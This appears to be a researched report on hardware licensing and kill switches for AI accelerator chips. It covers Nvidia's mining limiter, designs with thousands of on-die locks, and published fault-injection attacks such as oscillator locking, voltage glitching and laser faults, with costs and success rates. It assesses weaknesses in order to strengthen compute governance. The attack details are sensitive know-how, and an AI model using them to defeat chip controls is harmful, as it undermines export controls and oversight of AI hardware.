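Nvidia has tried to limit how customers use their own chips. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. Miners earn money by running a particular calculation as many times per second as they can, a speed called the hash rate. On February 18, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, would detect the mining calculation and slow it down.

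Nvidia said that users could not remove the limiter because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*.

The card went on sale on February 25, and within three weeks Nvidia itself released a driver that removed the limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported on March 16 that driver 470.05 had gone out to developers and to people testing early versions of Windows. Nvidia said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development, and withdrew the driver. But copies had already spread, and the cards accepted them because they had a genuine Nvidia signature and no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Some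 other checks still worked, including one that looked for the narrow data connections common in mining machines.

Nvidia could fix this only on new cards. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that cards shipped from mid-May required driver 466.27 or later. Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown fuses in the new chips so that they would reject older firmware, and that the newer firmware rejected older drivers. Rollback protection that only compared version numbers would have accepted the faulty driver, 470.05, because Nvidia develops several series of drivers in parallel and 470.05 was older than 466.27 despite its higher number.

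In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards already sold would be unaffected.

Outsiders then defeated the limiter without Nvidia's help. The first partial unlocking tool appeared in August 2021, according to *NiceHash Officially Cracks NVIDIA LHR Limiter on Windows Linux Platforms*. Such tools reached up to 70% of normal speed, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash restored full speed on all limited cards except two models with the newest version of the limiter, and did not explain how. A rival program, NBMiner, soon did the same on Linux, according to Neowin's *NBMiner brings 100% Nvidia LHR unlock to Linux for the first time*. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces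 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that NiceHash then got the two remaining models to 90% of full speed.

Hackers also attacked Nvidia directly. In early 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole data from the company and demanded that it release a way around the limiter. Nvidia did not meet the demand, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's stolen data is being used to disguise malware as GPU drivers*. The leaked data included two of the certificates that Nvidia used to sign drivers and other programs, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. There is no indication that the group obtained the keys that sign the chips' firmware, which would be the valuable ones in a licensing scheme.

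The limiter doesn't seem to have helped gamers much. TechPowerUp attributes the end of the shortage to a crash in cryptocurrency prices and a redesign of Ethereum that ended mining on graphics cards.

### How much the precedent shows

The accidental driver release is the most relevant part of this history for licensing. Engineers working on locked chips would sometimes need firmware that skips the license check, and if one signed copy leaked, it could unlock every chip whose minimum firmware version allowed it. Nvidia could reduce the risk by signing development firmware with a separate key that only its own test chips accept.

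The later unlocks are weaker evidence. The limiter had to distinguish mining from everything else a graphics card does, so mining software may have succeeded by disguising its work. Petrie expected licensing to be simpler because the firmware counts clock cycles regardless of what they are used for. Petrie's check would also run on the chip, while much of the limiter was in a driver on the owner's computer. But because NiceHash kept its method secret, outsiders can't tell whether it would also work on a license check.

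On the other hand, the incentive to break a license check would be much stronger. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 at full speed earned a miner about $5 a day, so the limiter cost the card's owner a few dollars a day at most. A license check could make a $25,000 chip useless. Miners could also unlock their cards with software, without opening them. Once someone had written that software, anyone could download it, so unlocking each additional card cost almost nothing.

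### Whether to deploy it anyway

The best argument for firmware licensing is how quickly the stock of chips is growing. If computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, about 84% of capacity two years from now will be in chips not yet sold. The manufacturer could load licensing firmware onto these chips at the factory and raise the minimum firmware version before shipping them, instead of leaving them unlocked until a hardware design is ready.

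Chips already sold are harder to lock, because their owners can avoid the lock by not installing the update. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Owners could use attestation to prove that they had updated, provided that they couldn't extract the key that signs it. These incentives might work on a cloud company, but they wouldn't work on the owners of chips already smuggled into China, who have no reason to cooperate.

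Petrie also argues that starting with firmware would ease the move to a hardware lock, because both could use the same licenses and approval process. Only the approval process would carry over, because each chip in Petrie's 2025 design needs about a thousand signed nonces at a time instead of one numbered license file.

There is little public evidence on whether the firmware version would work. In May 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* described research on licensing for AI hardware as "nascent". The only commercial precedent it gave was Intel On Demand, and it left open whether existing secure boot is suitable for licensing. In 2026, Ansari's survey still found no prototype. Petrie's one-year timetable would have ended in April 2025, though Petrie warned when giving it that the time needed was hard to estimate without details that chip makers don't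 publish.

The main danger is that a government might relax its export controls because it trusts the licensing mechanism. Petrie suggests that manufacturers might adopt licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. If someone then found a flaw a few weeks after delivery, the government could not get the chips back.

Petrie proposes paying researchers to report flaws, and possibly relaxing export controls if they find no serious ones. But a flaw that unlocked 10,000 H100s could be worth up to $250 million to a smuggler, compared with the $20 million budget of the government cybersecurity challenge that Petrie offers as a model. Someone who found such a flaw might well prefer to sell it, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that no serious flaws exist.

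Firmware licensing therefore looks worthwhile on chips that a government would approve for export anyway, because it gives smugglers an obstacle they don't face now. But it is a poor reason to approve a sale that the government would otherwise refuse.

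## Thousands of separate locks inside one chip

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of complete locks through the circuits of each accelerator. An owner has to defeat nearly all of them without damaging the chip, whereas a firmware lock fails if any one part of it fails.

### Why the lock moves onto the die

A dedicated security chip beside the accelerator would let designers concentrate their defenses in one place, but the owner could record its "cleared to run" signal and replay it. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the accelerator would also accept a replay of the encrypted signal. To detect a replay, the accelerator has to generate a fresh nonce and check the reply. That check is itself a lock inside the accelerator, so the separate chip only carries messages.

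The main alternative is a sealed box that holds both chips and destroys itself if someone opens it. In *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, the LessWrong discussion in which robo proposed toll units, Cale doubted that such a box would stop a state. In *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU*, Cale reports hearing from people who had worked at Apple and Intel that changing a finished chip's logic without breaking it is so hard that they would look for another way in. That is secondhand opinion about chips in general, but it points toward putting the check on the accelerator's own die.

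A single lock on the die still gives the chip's owner a single target. The security module that CNAS (2024) sketched would block an AI chip that lacked up-to-date firmware or a required license. But the module would have to signal the rest of the chip, and an owner who altered that connection could bypass the module, however well it was hardened.

Nesov's answer was to put many copies of the license check on each chip. An AI accelerator has at least 80 billion transistors, far more than a license check needs. With copies all over the die, an attacker would have to change connections several layers down in many places without damaging the layers above. Nesov expected this to be infeasible for 10,000 chips, but said the judgment rested on general principle, not specific knowledge of chip editing.

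### The parts of a security block

Each of Petrie's blocks controls part of the chip's ordinary work, called its "essential logic". The signature checker takes up nearly all the space in each block, while the noise source needs fewer than 100 gates. Petrie suggests duplicating the allowance counter so that altering one copy has no effect.

The essential logic stops an owner from simply cutting the block out. Some blocks might add numbers, while others route data. The function has to be simple enough to fit inside the block, but the chip has to need it all the time. Petrie would put the security transistors right beside the essential ones to make editing risky. robo suggested arranging the circuit so that any large blob at one voltage stops the chip, because a smear of solder might otherwise hold a counter permanently at a high value.

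The chip's clock speed restricts where the blocks can go. At 1.4 billion clock cycles a second, a signal has about 0.7 nanoseconds to get from one stage of a circuit to the next, and an extra check in its path adds delay. Petrie therefore proposes placing blocks where signals arrive with time to spare. Chip designers routinely add ready-made circuits from other companies, so adding a block would be familiar work, but Petrie accepts that adding thousands could complicate the layout.

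Collecting the nonces is easier. Robo pointed out that a single slow line could collect them from every block in turn. The line needs no special protection, because a block's security doesn't depend on anything outside the block.

### How much silicon the blocks need

Petrie starts from a compact ECDSA circuit of about 9,000 gates and allows four transistors per gate. That gives 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

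Ansari finds the space allowed for each block tight. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that defenses against physical attack take up space, and Petrie's estimate leaves them out. Ansari lists three: glitch detectors, calculations that take the same time whatever the data, and masking, which mixes random values into a calculation to hide it from someone measuring the chip's power use.

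The last two mainly protect secrets, so they matter less for Petrie's main block, which has none, than for the variants that store one. Even without them, 40,000 transistors seems too few. The signature checker leaves only about 4,000 for everything else. A one-bit storage circuit takes roughly 20 transistors, so a 128-bit nonce and a 46-bit counter would use about 3,500 of those before adding a glitch detector or a second counter.

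The 9,000-gate figure is also a low starting point. It comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, by Erich Wenger and Michael Hutter, which describes a processor for a 163-bit curve. Breaking that curve would take an attacker about 2⁸⁰ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the 256-bit curves now in common use.

Longer numbers need bigger circuits. *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) describes processors that took 9,300 gates for a 191-bit curve and 11,600 for a 192-bit curve of another type. Those processors only multiplied a point on the curve, which is the basic operation. A complete ECDSA circuit needs more arithmetic and usually a hash function, which condenses a message to a fixed length. An earlier processor that Wenger and Hutter cite handled curves of up to 256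 bits and took 24,000 to 31,000 gates.

Tripling the block is therefore a reasonable test of Ansari's objection. The tripled block has room for 27,000 gates for the signature checker, with 12,000 transistors left for the rest.

| Transistors per block | Share of an H100 with 1,000 blocks | Share with 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (Petrie's estimate) | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 120,000 (tripled) | 0.15% | 1.5% |
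| 400,000 (ten times larger) | 0.5% | 5% |

At triple the size, 10,000 blocks exceed Petrie's upper limit of 1% but still take up only a small part of the chip. Their share of the die's area could be somewhat higher than these figures, because logic takes more room per transistor than the memory that fills much of an accelerator. Even so, Ansari's point weakens Petrie's estimate for a single block much more than it weakens the design as a whole. A manufacturer short of space could also use 3,000 large blocks instead of 10,000 small ones.

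Checking a signature would be fast enough. The 163-bit processor takes 285,000 clock cycles to multiply a point, and checking a signature takes about two of these multiplications. At an AI chip's clock rate, the check would take 0.4 milliseconds, while a license lasts hours or days.

A high block count also lets model weights leak faster through the nonces, a risk that Petrie's figures obscure because they assume different block counts. The estimate of 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip fits roughly 1,000 blocks, while the area estimate uses 10,000, which would produce 160 kilobytes. If 10,000 such chips renewed their licenses twice a day, they would send out 3.2 gigabytes daily. At that rate, a compromised data center could leak a terabyte of model weights in about ten months, instead of the nearly 14 years it would take at 10 kilobytes per chip.

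### Winning thousands of times

A defender in computer security usually has to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that a chip full of locks reverses this, because the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip. If *q* is the chance of defeating one block cleanly and the chip has *N* blocks, then

chance of unlocking the chip = *q*ᴺ

An owner who succeeds 99% of the time on each block would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of unlocking a 1,000-block chip. The owner would ruin about 23,000 chips for each one that works. At $25,000 a chip, the hardware alone would cost nearly $580 million per working chip.

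The result depends heavily on how reliable the attack is.

| Success rate per block | Chance of unlocking 1,000 blocks | Chance of unlocking 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

An owner with many spare chips can practice, and a machine that repeats one operation thousands of times may become very reliable. At a 99% success rate per block, an attack on 1,000 blocks would almost certainly fail, but at 99.99% it would usually work. Using ten times as many blocks would offset a tenfold cut in the failure rate per block.

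The formula also assumes that each failure is final, which makes sense for a physical edit that may destroy the circuit around the block. But if an attack fails harmlessly, the owner can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, defeating 1,000 blocks one after another would then take about 100,000 tries, which a machine might manage. The owner would still have to keep the defeated blocks open while working on the others.

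Ansari considers it a weakness that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. For international verification, Ansari prefers a separate processor that enforces the rules from inside a sealed enclosure, but acknowledges that this creates a single point of failure. An attacker who gets inside the enclosure may gain everything, while one who reaches an exposed block gains only a public key and a thousandth or less of the chip's locks. The two protections can also be combined, and Petrie lists enclosures as an addition to the blocks.

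### How the blocks could fail together

Multiplying *q* by itself 1,000 times is valid only if the attacks on different blocks succeed or fail independently. But designers would generate all the blocks on a die from the same circuit description, so a mistake in it would appear in every block. The blocks may also share a power line and clock, so one disturbance could affect many of them. Storage circuits power up in an unpredictable state, and the blocks may rely on a shared reset line to set their allowances to zero. If the reset failed, every counter could start with an arbitrary allowance. An attacker might also reach all the counters at once through the test circuits that factories use to read and set bits inside a chip.

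Suppose there is a probability *c* that some shared weakness opens all the blocks together. The chance of unlocking a chip becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᴺ

If *c* is 5%, the total is also about 5%, more than a thousand times the figure for independent attacks. Increasing the number of blocks from 1,000 to 10,000 hardly changes the total. If the flaw exists, the owner can probably unlock every chip rather than one in twenty.

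*Fault Attacks on ECC Signature Verification* (Schneider, Auer and Wagner, 2025) shows how such a flaw could arise. It examines attacks that cause errors in a device while it checks a signature. The paper finds that ECDSA's mathematics withstands such errors, but that two open-source secure-boot programs, MCUboot and wolfBoot, do not. Both programs had protections against induced errors, but the cryptographic libraries they relied on had none. Skipping a single instruction was enough to make a device accept a trivially forged signature.

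The 9,000-gate circuit in Petrie's design is also a small processor running a program, so an unprotected program would put the same weakness in every block. The owner would still have to cause the error in each block separately, unless one disturbance could affect many at once.

In reply, Petrie proposes mixing different kinds of block on the same chip, including some with signature algorithms that should resist quantum computers. If two kinds of block each had a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. Each kind must also be able to stop the chip on its own, or an attacker could keep the chip running by defeating just the other kind.

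Real designs would probably not be that independent, since the same engineers might make the same mistake twice. Petrie also suggests generating several physical layouts from one circuit description. This would hamper an attacker who had learned where to cut, but every layout would still contain the same logical errors. New signature algorithms would not help against a flaw in a counter that all the blocks shared. Some algorithms would also be less useful additions than others. Schneider and colleagues found that ECGDSA and ECSDSA, two relatives of ECDSA, let an attacker forge signatures after corrupting as little as one bit.

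### Workloads that avoid the blocks

An owner might bypass the blocks by changing a program so that it uses only parts of the chip without them, which is one of the attacks Petrie lists. This would be especially damaging because it needs no physical work. Once written, the program would run on every chip of that model, and the manufacturer could not add the missing blocks to chips it had already made.

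Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that every path for computation or data passes through several blocks. The audit would have to consider how each block behaves when it has no allowance. For example, if a switch with no allowance sent all its data left instead of blocking it, a programmer might arrange the work so that everything needed to go left.

It also matters which functions the blocks control. AI accelerators have several kinds of arithmetic circuit, so a programmer can often replace one operation with another. Judging by Ma and Forzani's simulations, blocks that controlled only the size of the L2 cache would barely slow a model while it generates an answer.

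*The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a similar example, a circuit that can cut off some banks of the fast memory available to a graphics processor's cores while the processor is running. This reduces bandwidth and slows the chip, with the aim of limiting it rather than halting it. A lock on one memory bank would therefore be weaker than a lock on a route that all results have to take.

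### Unlocking only part of a chip

Petrie first writes that an attacker would have to get past every block, and later that the attacker would have to disable the majority of them. The difference matters because accelerators can work with some parts disabled. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 processing cores, but Nvidia enables at most 132 of them in the chips it sells, which lets it use dies with a few defective cores.

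This suggests that an owner could unlock some cores and leave the rest locked. That is an inference from how manufacturers sell chips. Nobody has published such an attack, and Petrie does not discuss one. The owner would also need a way to keep work off the locked cores, which might be difficult.

The owner's odds could be much better if a chip can run with some of its cores still locked. Imagine a chip with 1,000 blocks, seven in each of its 132 cores and 76 in the circuits that all the cores depend on. An owner with a 99% success rate per block would unlock about 93% of the cores, and would unlock all 76 shared blocks 47% of the time. Nearly half the chips would then run, with around 123 cores each. If every block had to be unlocked, only 4 in 100,000 chips would run.

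Designers could move most of the blocks into the shared circuits. With all 1,000 there, the odds would return to 4 in 100,000, provided the chip needed every one of those circuits. Designers could also make a locked core jam the network that connects it to the other cores. The manufacturer would then have trouble selling a chip with a defective core, unless it could permanently disconnect that core at the factory in a way the owner could not imitate.

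### When the locks stop a lawful owner

Having thousands of locks hinders an attacker, but it also makes the chip more likely to fail for lawful users. If a chip needs every block to work, one block that wrongly stays locked can stop it. If each block had a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing this way during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 1,000 blocks would stop working, as would nearly 10% of chips with 10,000 blocks. A design error that affected every copy could disable the entire product line. Petrie expects the usual methods for testing chip components to keep this risk under control.

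The manufacturer could let the chip run with a few blocks shut, but the same tolerance would help an owner trying to break the locks. If a 1,000-block chip could work with up to ten blocks shut, an owner with a 99% success rate per block would unlock it about 58% of the time. Requiring very reliable blocks would be safer than tolerating faulty ones.

Nvidia argues on its blog that kill switches create "single points of failure" that adversaries could exploit, and compares them with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. Petrie's blocks avoid a single point of failure on the die, but the authorizer is still one because every chip depends on its licenses.

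A commenter on *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* warns that chips needing regular permission would disable scientific and other systems that have to stay off the internet, and would give whoever grants permission power over critical infrastructure. Carrying licenses in by hand would partly address the first concern. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, one round of nonces would total 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. But someone would have to carry that data out of a secure building and bring the licenses back before the allowance ran out. The second concern applies to any lock of this kind, however well the circuits work.

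### The closest thing to a prototype

Petrie's paper gives diagrams and estimates but no working circuit, and nobody has published a prototype since it came out in September 2025. A year later, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), chips that need a license to run were still a proposal.

The closest work is another Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote a kill-switch module in code used to generate circuits, then tested it on two graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module checks the processor's memory traffic for a 64-byte message from a trusted outside monitor. If the message is authentic, the module disables or slows the processor. It rejected replayed messages and took about 1,376 clock cycles to check each message.

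Forzani's module takes up less than a millionth of the processor's area, so ten thousand circuits of that size would need less than 1% of the die. This supports Petrie's claim that small authentication circuits take up little area. It is weaker support for Petrie's main block, because Forzani's module uses a stored secret key and a counter instead of the more demanding public-key check.

The thesis also doesn't test the main claim about redundancy. It adds one module to each processor, and the module acts when a message arrives, so an owner who blocked the message could keep computing. A test of Petrie's design would need a processor with many blocks that start out locked, which people then tried to use without a license. It could measure how much useful work the processor still did with some of the blocks unlocked, which nobody can yet determine from a diagram.

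## Attacks through power, clock, heat and light

The owner controls an accelerator's power, clock signal and cooling, so they can attack the lock without changing the chip's wiring. The equipment is often cheap, and a disturbance on a shared power line might reach many blocks at once. An owner could try to make the nonces repeat, so that old licenses work again, or to cause errors in a block's circuits while they check a license.

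### Where the random bits come from

The ring oscillator in Petrie's block is a loop of inverters, gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. With an odd number of inverters, the loop never settles, so its output keeps switching. Random electrical noise makes each switch come slightly early or late, an effect called jitter. A second oscillator samples the ring's output at intervals, and if enough jitter has built up since the last sample, nobody can predict whether the next one will be 0 or 1.

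*On Entropy and Bit Patterns of Ring Oscillator Jitter* (2021) traces these generators back to the "electronic roulette wheel" behind the RAND Corporation's tables of random digits in the late 1940s. It also explains why designers must measure a ring's entropy, or how unpredictable its output really is, before deciding how often to sample the ring. A number with 20 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as the results of 20 coin tosses, however many digits it has.

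Most generators then process the raw bits to even out the 0s and 1s. This step can hide a failure, because if the jitter disappears, the processing circuit keeps running and produces a repeating sequence that may still look random at a glance.

### Locking the oscillators together

Oscillators tend to synchronize with a strong outside signal. Markettos and Moore (2009), in *The Frequency Injection Attack on Ring-Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generators*, used this against two commercial security products by adding a small alternating voltage to their power supplies. The ring oscillators followed the added signal, so any remaining jitter affected them all equally, leaving almost no differences between them for a random number generator to measure.

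One target was a secure microcontroller used in cash machines that had an anti-probing coating and tamper-detection circuits. Under attack, its 64-bit random numbers had about 3,300 possible values instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and its 32-bit numbers had 225 instead of 4.3 billion. The supply voltage stayed within the permitted range, and the chip never reported a fault.

The other target was a bank card from 2004. Its random numbers normally passed 187 of the 188 tests in a standard statistical suite, but passed only 28 under attack. The card could still make payments. Markettos and Moore used laboratory instruments, but estimated that the parts for a real attack on a cash machine would cost tens of dollars.

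Extending the estimate for the microcontroller to 128 bits gives about two million possible nonces. An owner of 10,000 licensed chips with 1,000 blocks each receives ten million licenses each round. If the blocks used such a generator, one round of licenses would cover about 99% of the possible nonces.

That microcontroller dates from 1995, and its generator compared only two rings. *EM Attacks on TRNG*, a set of slides from a French laboratory, lists this among the attack's limits, along with the need to modify the circuit board, but an accelerator's owner can do that. Using more rings doesn't necessarily help. *Electromagnetic Attacks on Ring Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generator* reports that an electromagnetic field, applied without touching the chip, strongly affected a generator with fifty rings.

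*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes another group's attack, which influenced a generator through its power cable from 40 centimeters away, using a third of a watt. That generator consisted of separate logic chips, which are easier to disturb than circuits on one die. According to the survey, every attack published by then had bypassed the target's voltage regulation. An accelerator's owner can bypass regulators on the board, but not any filtering built into the die. Markettos and Moore suggested such filtering as a defense but left open how much it would help.

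The evidence conflicts on whether the rings should be equal in length, so a manufacturer would have to test its own circuit. Markettos and Moore expected rings of equal length to be much easier to lock, because they share a natural frequency. But Senden (2015) tested several designs with electromagnetic signals in *Biasing a ring-oscillator based true random number generator* and found that those with unequal rings were more vulnerable.

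An attack can also come from inside the chip. Koyen, Peetermans and colleagues attacked random number generators on programmable chips using only the chips' own logic (*Attacking Hardware Random Number Generators in a Multi-Tenant Scenario*). Of their three methods, manipulating the voltage worked best, according to *Attacks on Lightweight Hardware-Based Security Primitives* (2020). The same survey describes a generator that lost little entropy under three kinds of attack, so resistance is possible.

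Petrie proposes combining several noise sources with XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. If the sources are independent, the combined bit is at least as unpredictable as the best of them. Several ring oscillators on one power line may not be independent, since one signal could lock them all. Different kinds of noise source would be better. Blocks that use a stored count instead of a random nonce avoid the problem.

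Cooling looks like a much weaker attack on the rings. In the formula that Markettos and Moore use, jitter from thermal noise grows with the square root of absolute temperature. If nothing else changed, cooling a chip from 80°C to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196°C, would cut the jitter by only about half. A designer could make up for this by sampling about five times less often.

### A year of collected licenses

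A partial loss of randomness can be enough, because a large customer collects so many licenses. An owner of 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day, receives

10⁴ × 10³ × 2 × 365 = 7.3 × 10⁹ licenses a year

Suppose that the owner keeps the blocks' noise sources disturbed all year, so that each 128-bit nonce has only 32 bits of entropy. There are then about 4.3 × 10⁹ possible nonces, and the share for which the owner holds a license after a year is

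1 − *e*^(−7.3/4.3) ≈ 82%

With 40 bits of entropy the share would be 0.7%, and with 64 bits it would be about one in 2.5 billion. The owner has to disturb the chips while collecting the licenses. Disturbing them only after permission runs out would not help, because the old licenses would be for truly random nonces.

A license in Petrie's main design isn't tied to a particular block, so the owner could also use the collection on smuggled chips if they came from a batch with the same key and the owner disturbed them in the same way.

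The usefulness of 82% coverage depends on when a block draws a new nonce. If it draws one on every request, the owner can keep requesting them, and about five rounds would unlock all 1,000 blocks. If it keeps the same nonce until it receives a valid license or loses power, the owner has to restart the whole chip to change the nonces that don't match. Restarting also resets the other blocks' allowances to zero, so all 1,000 nonces have to match at once. For an even chance on each restart, the owner would need about 99.93% coverage, which would take more than four years to collect. Keeping the nonce fixed requires almost nothing extra of the designer, but it only delays an owner whose blocks have so little entropy.

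The authorizer could also check for repeated nonces. Truly random 128-bit nonces would practically never repeat, whereas nonces with 32 bits of entropy would produce about 11,600 repeated pairs in the first round. This would catch an accidental generator failure or a careless owner. But a careful owner could evade the check by holding back the repeats, using the licenses already on file for them, and submitting made-up random numbers in their place to keep the number of requests steady.

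A better remedy is to include a serial number, stored in the block, in the message that the authorizer signs. Each block could then reuse only its own 730 licenses a year. Even with 32 bits of entropy, a new nonce would match one of them only once in 5.9 million draws on average. At one draw per second, finding a match would take an average of 68 days, for a license that lasts half a day. Petrie gives serial numbers only to the blocks that count their licenses, but this calculation is a good reason to add them to the blocks that use random nonces as well. Every block would then need some memory that the factory writes individually.

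### Resetting or freezing the allowance

Cutting the power is the simplest attack on a stored counter. Petrie's block records how much permission is left and starts at zero, so a reset only takes permission away. A prepaid device that recorded how much credit its owner had spent would instead give free credit if a power cut erased the record.

The block has to set the counter to zero itself rather than rely on the memory losing its contents, because chilled memory can keep its data through a short power cut. A surviving allowance does little harm, since it preserves only work that the authorizer has already permitted. A surviving nonce is more serious because the block would accept the old license again, so the block has to generate a new nonce every time it powers on.

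An owner could also try to stop the counter from falling. Making it miss one step gains a single operation out of about 6 × 10¹³. A fault that changes the highest bit of a 46-bit counter could gain 3.5 × 10¹³ operations, or about seven hours of work at 1.4 billion operations a second. A fault that makes the counter step past zero and wrap around to its maximum would gain 14 hours. Petrie's duplicate counter would make both attacks harder.

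Even a successful fault of this kind works only temporarily. The counter falls again, so the owner has to repeat the attack on every block in less than a day.

### What faults cost and how often they work

Each stage of a digital circuit has to finish its calculation before the next tick of the clock. A drop in supply voltage makes the transistors switch more slowly, and an extra tick gives the stage less time, so either may cause the circuit to store a wrong value or a processor to skip an instruction. An electromagnetic pulse can cause the same faults in a small area of the chip, and a laser can change individual bits by freeing electric charge in the silicon.

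Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of these attacks, give the following estimates. Each success rate comes from a single experiment.

| Type of fault | Equipment cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock | $50–600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | about 2% |
| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | about 100% |

The experiments attacked different chips, so the rates don't rank the methods reliably. The survey also cites clock faults that worked every time on a chip the attackers had studied well. Laser equipment prices vary widely too, from about $500 for one open-source design to as much as $150,000 for a commercial station, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser based processor hacking*.

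### A one-dollar chip with a $20,000 prize

The best public test of fault defenses involves the RP2350, a microcontroller that sells for about a dollar. Raspberry Pi, the British computer maker, released it in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person who could recover a secret number from a locked chip. The chip runs only signed firmware. Its four glitch detectors halt it when they sense a disturbance in the power supply, and a coprocessor double-checks important steps and adds random delays.

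Nobody won in the first month, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. By then it had four valid entries, and it paid the full prize for each, according to the company's *Security through transparency*. Three entries injected faults into the chip, and the fourth, from the security company IOActive, read the chip's antifuse memory with an ion beam.

Aedan Cullen attacked the power supply of the antifuse memory, which holds the chip's security settings. Dropping that supply at the right moment made the memory return a fixed value instead of the real settings, and this value turned the chip's debugging functions back on. Keysight, a company that tests chips against such attacks, estimates that the equipment costs well under $1,000 (*Security Highlight*, 2025). A hobbyist who sells fault-injection tools took the chip off its board, cut a connection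 by hand, and repeated the attack, succeeding in 2.5% of attempts (mkesenheimer, *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*).

Cullen's attack also matters for the blocks in which Petrie would count licenses with antifuses. If the owner could make the memory return the same wrong count each time, the nonce would repeat, even if the block could still write to the antifuses. The public key is safer, because Petrie would build it into the wiring.

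Marius Muench used a brief drop in the main supply to make the processor skip one instruction, after which it ran unsigned code. The designers had protected the code that accepted the relevant command but not the code that carried it out. The detectors were also less effective than expected because they suited a 150 MHz clock, while this part of startup ran on a slower one, according to slides for *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025). Muench called the work a "multi-month project" with many dead ends.

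Kévin Courdesses used a laser system that cost less than €1,000 to build. One pulse made the chip check the signature on a genuine copy of the firmware and then run a different copy. This is the closest of the three to an attack on a license check, because the chip verified the signature correctly and still ran unauthorized code. The detectors did not react because the light disturbed only a small part of the die.

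Raspberry Pi had also hired a team from the training company Hextree to test the chip. The team used electromagnetic pulses to cause two precisely timed errors fairly reliably, and found that an attacker could measure the coprocessor's random delays from outside. Afterwards Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its detectors worked, how hard it was to cause multiple errors, and how much a laser attack would cost.

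Some of these attacks would be easier to repeat on many chips than others. Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks need irreversible changes to each chip, while Muench's and Hextree's don't (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025, *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix*). Keysight thinks someone could repeat the voltage attacks for less than $100 per device by adding a modchip, a small circuit that carries out an attack automatically.

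In July 2025 the company announced a revised chip that blocks all four fault attacks (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*). By then it had sold more than half a million boards with the original RP2350. Users of those boards can block two of the attacks by changing settings, but Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks have no remedy on the old chips. A flaw in the wiring of an accelerator's lock would also have no remedy on chips already sold.

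### Twelve years for the Xbox One

Game consoles are closer to a locked accelerator in one respect, because the manufacturer is trying to control a machine that someone else owns. In 2026 Markus Gaasedelen showed the first successful attack on the startup code of Microsoft's Xbox One, more than twelve years after the console's release. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* (2026) describes two voltage drops during startup, one that stopped the security processor from turning on its memory protection and another that made it jump to the attacker's code.

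Each drop worked about 1% of the time, so both worked together in about one of every 10,000 attempts. At an illustrative rate of one attempt per second, 10,000 attempts would take less than three hours. Most of the effort went into finding the right timing, for which Gaasedelen had to build measuring equipment and make millions of trial runs. Microsoft had added random delays to the startup process to make the timing hard to find, but they did not prevent the attack.

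Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update, because the code is part of the silicon. TechSpot (2026) reports speculation that someone will build a modchip to exploit it, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls the attack impractical for widespread use and says it works only on the original model. Other consoles were hacked sooner. TechSpot describes a similar attack on the earlier Xbox 360, using the chip's reset line, and Liu and colleagues list a modification for the Nintendo Switch among real-world uses of voltage or clock faults.

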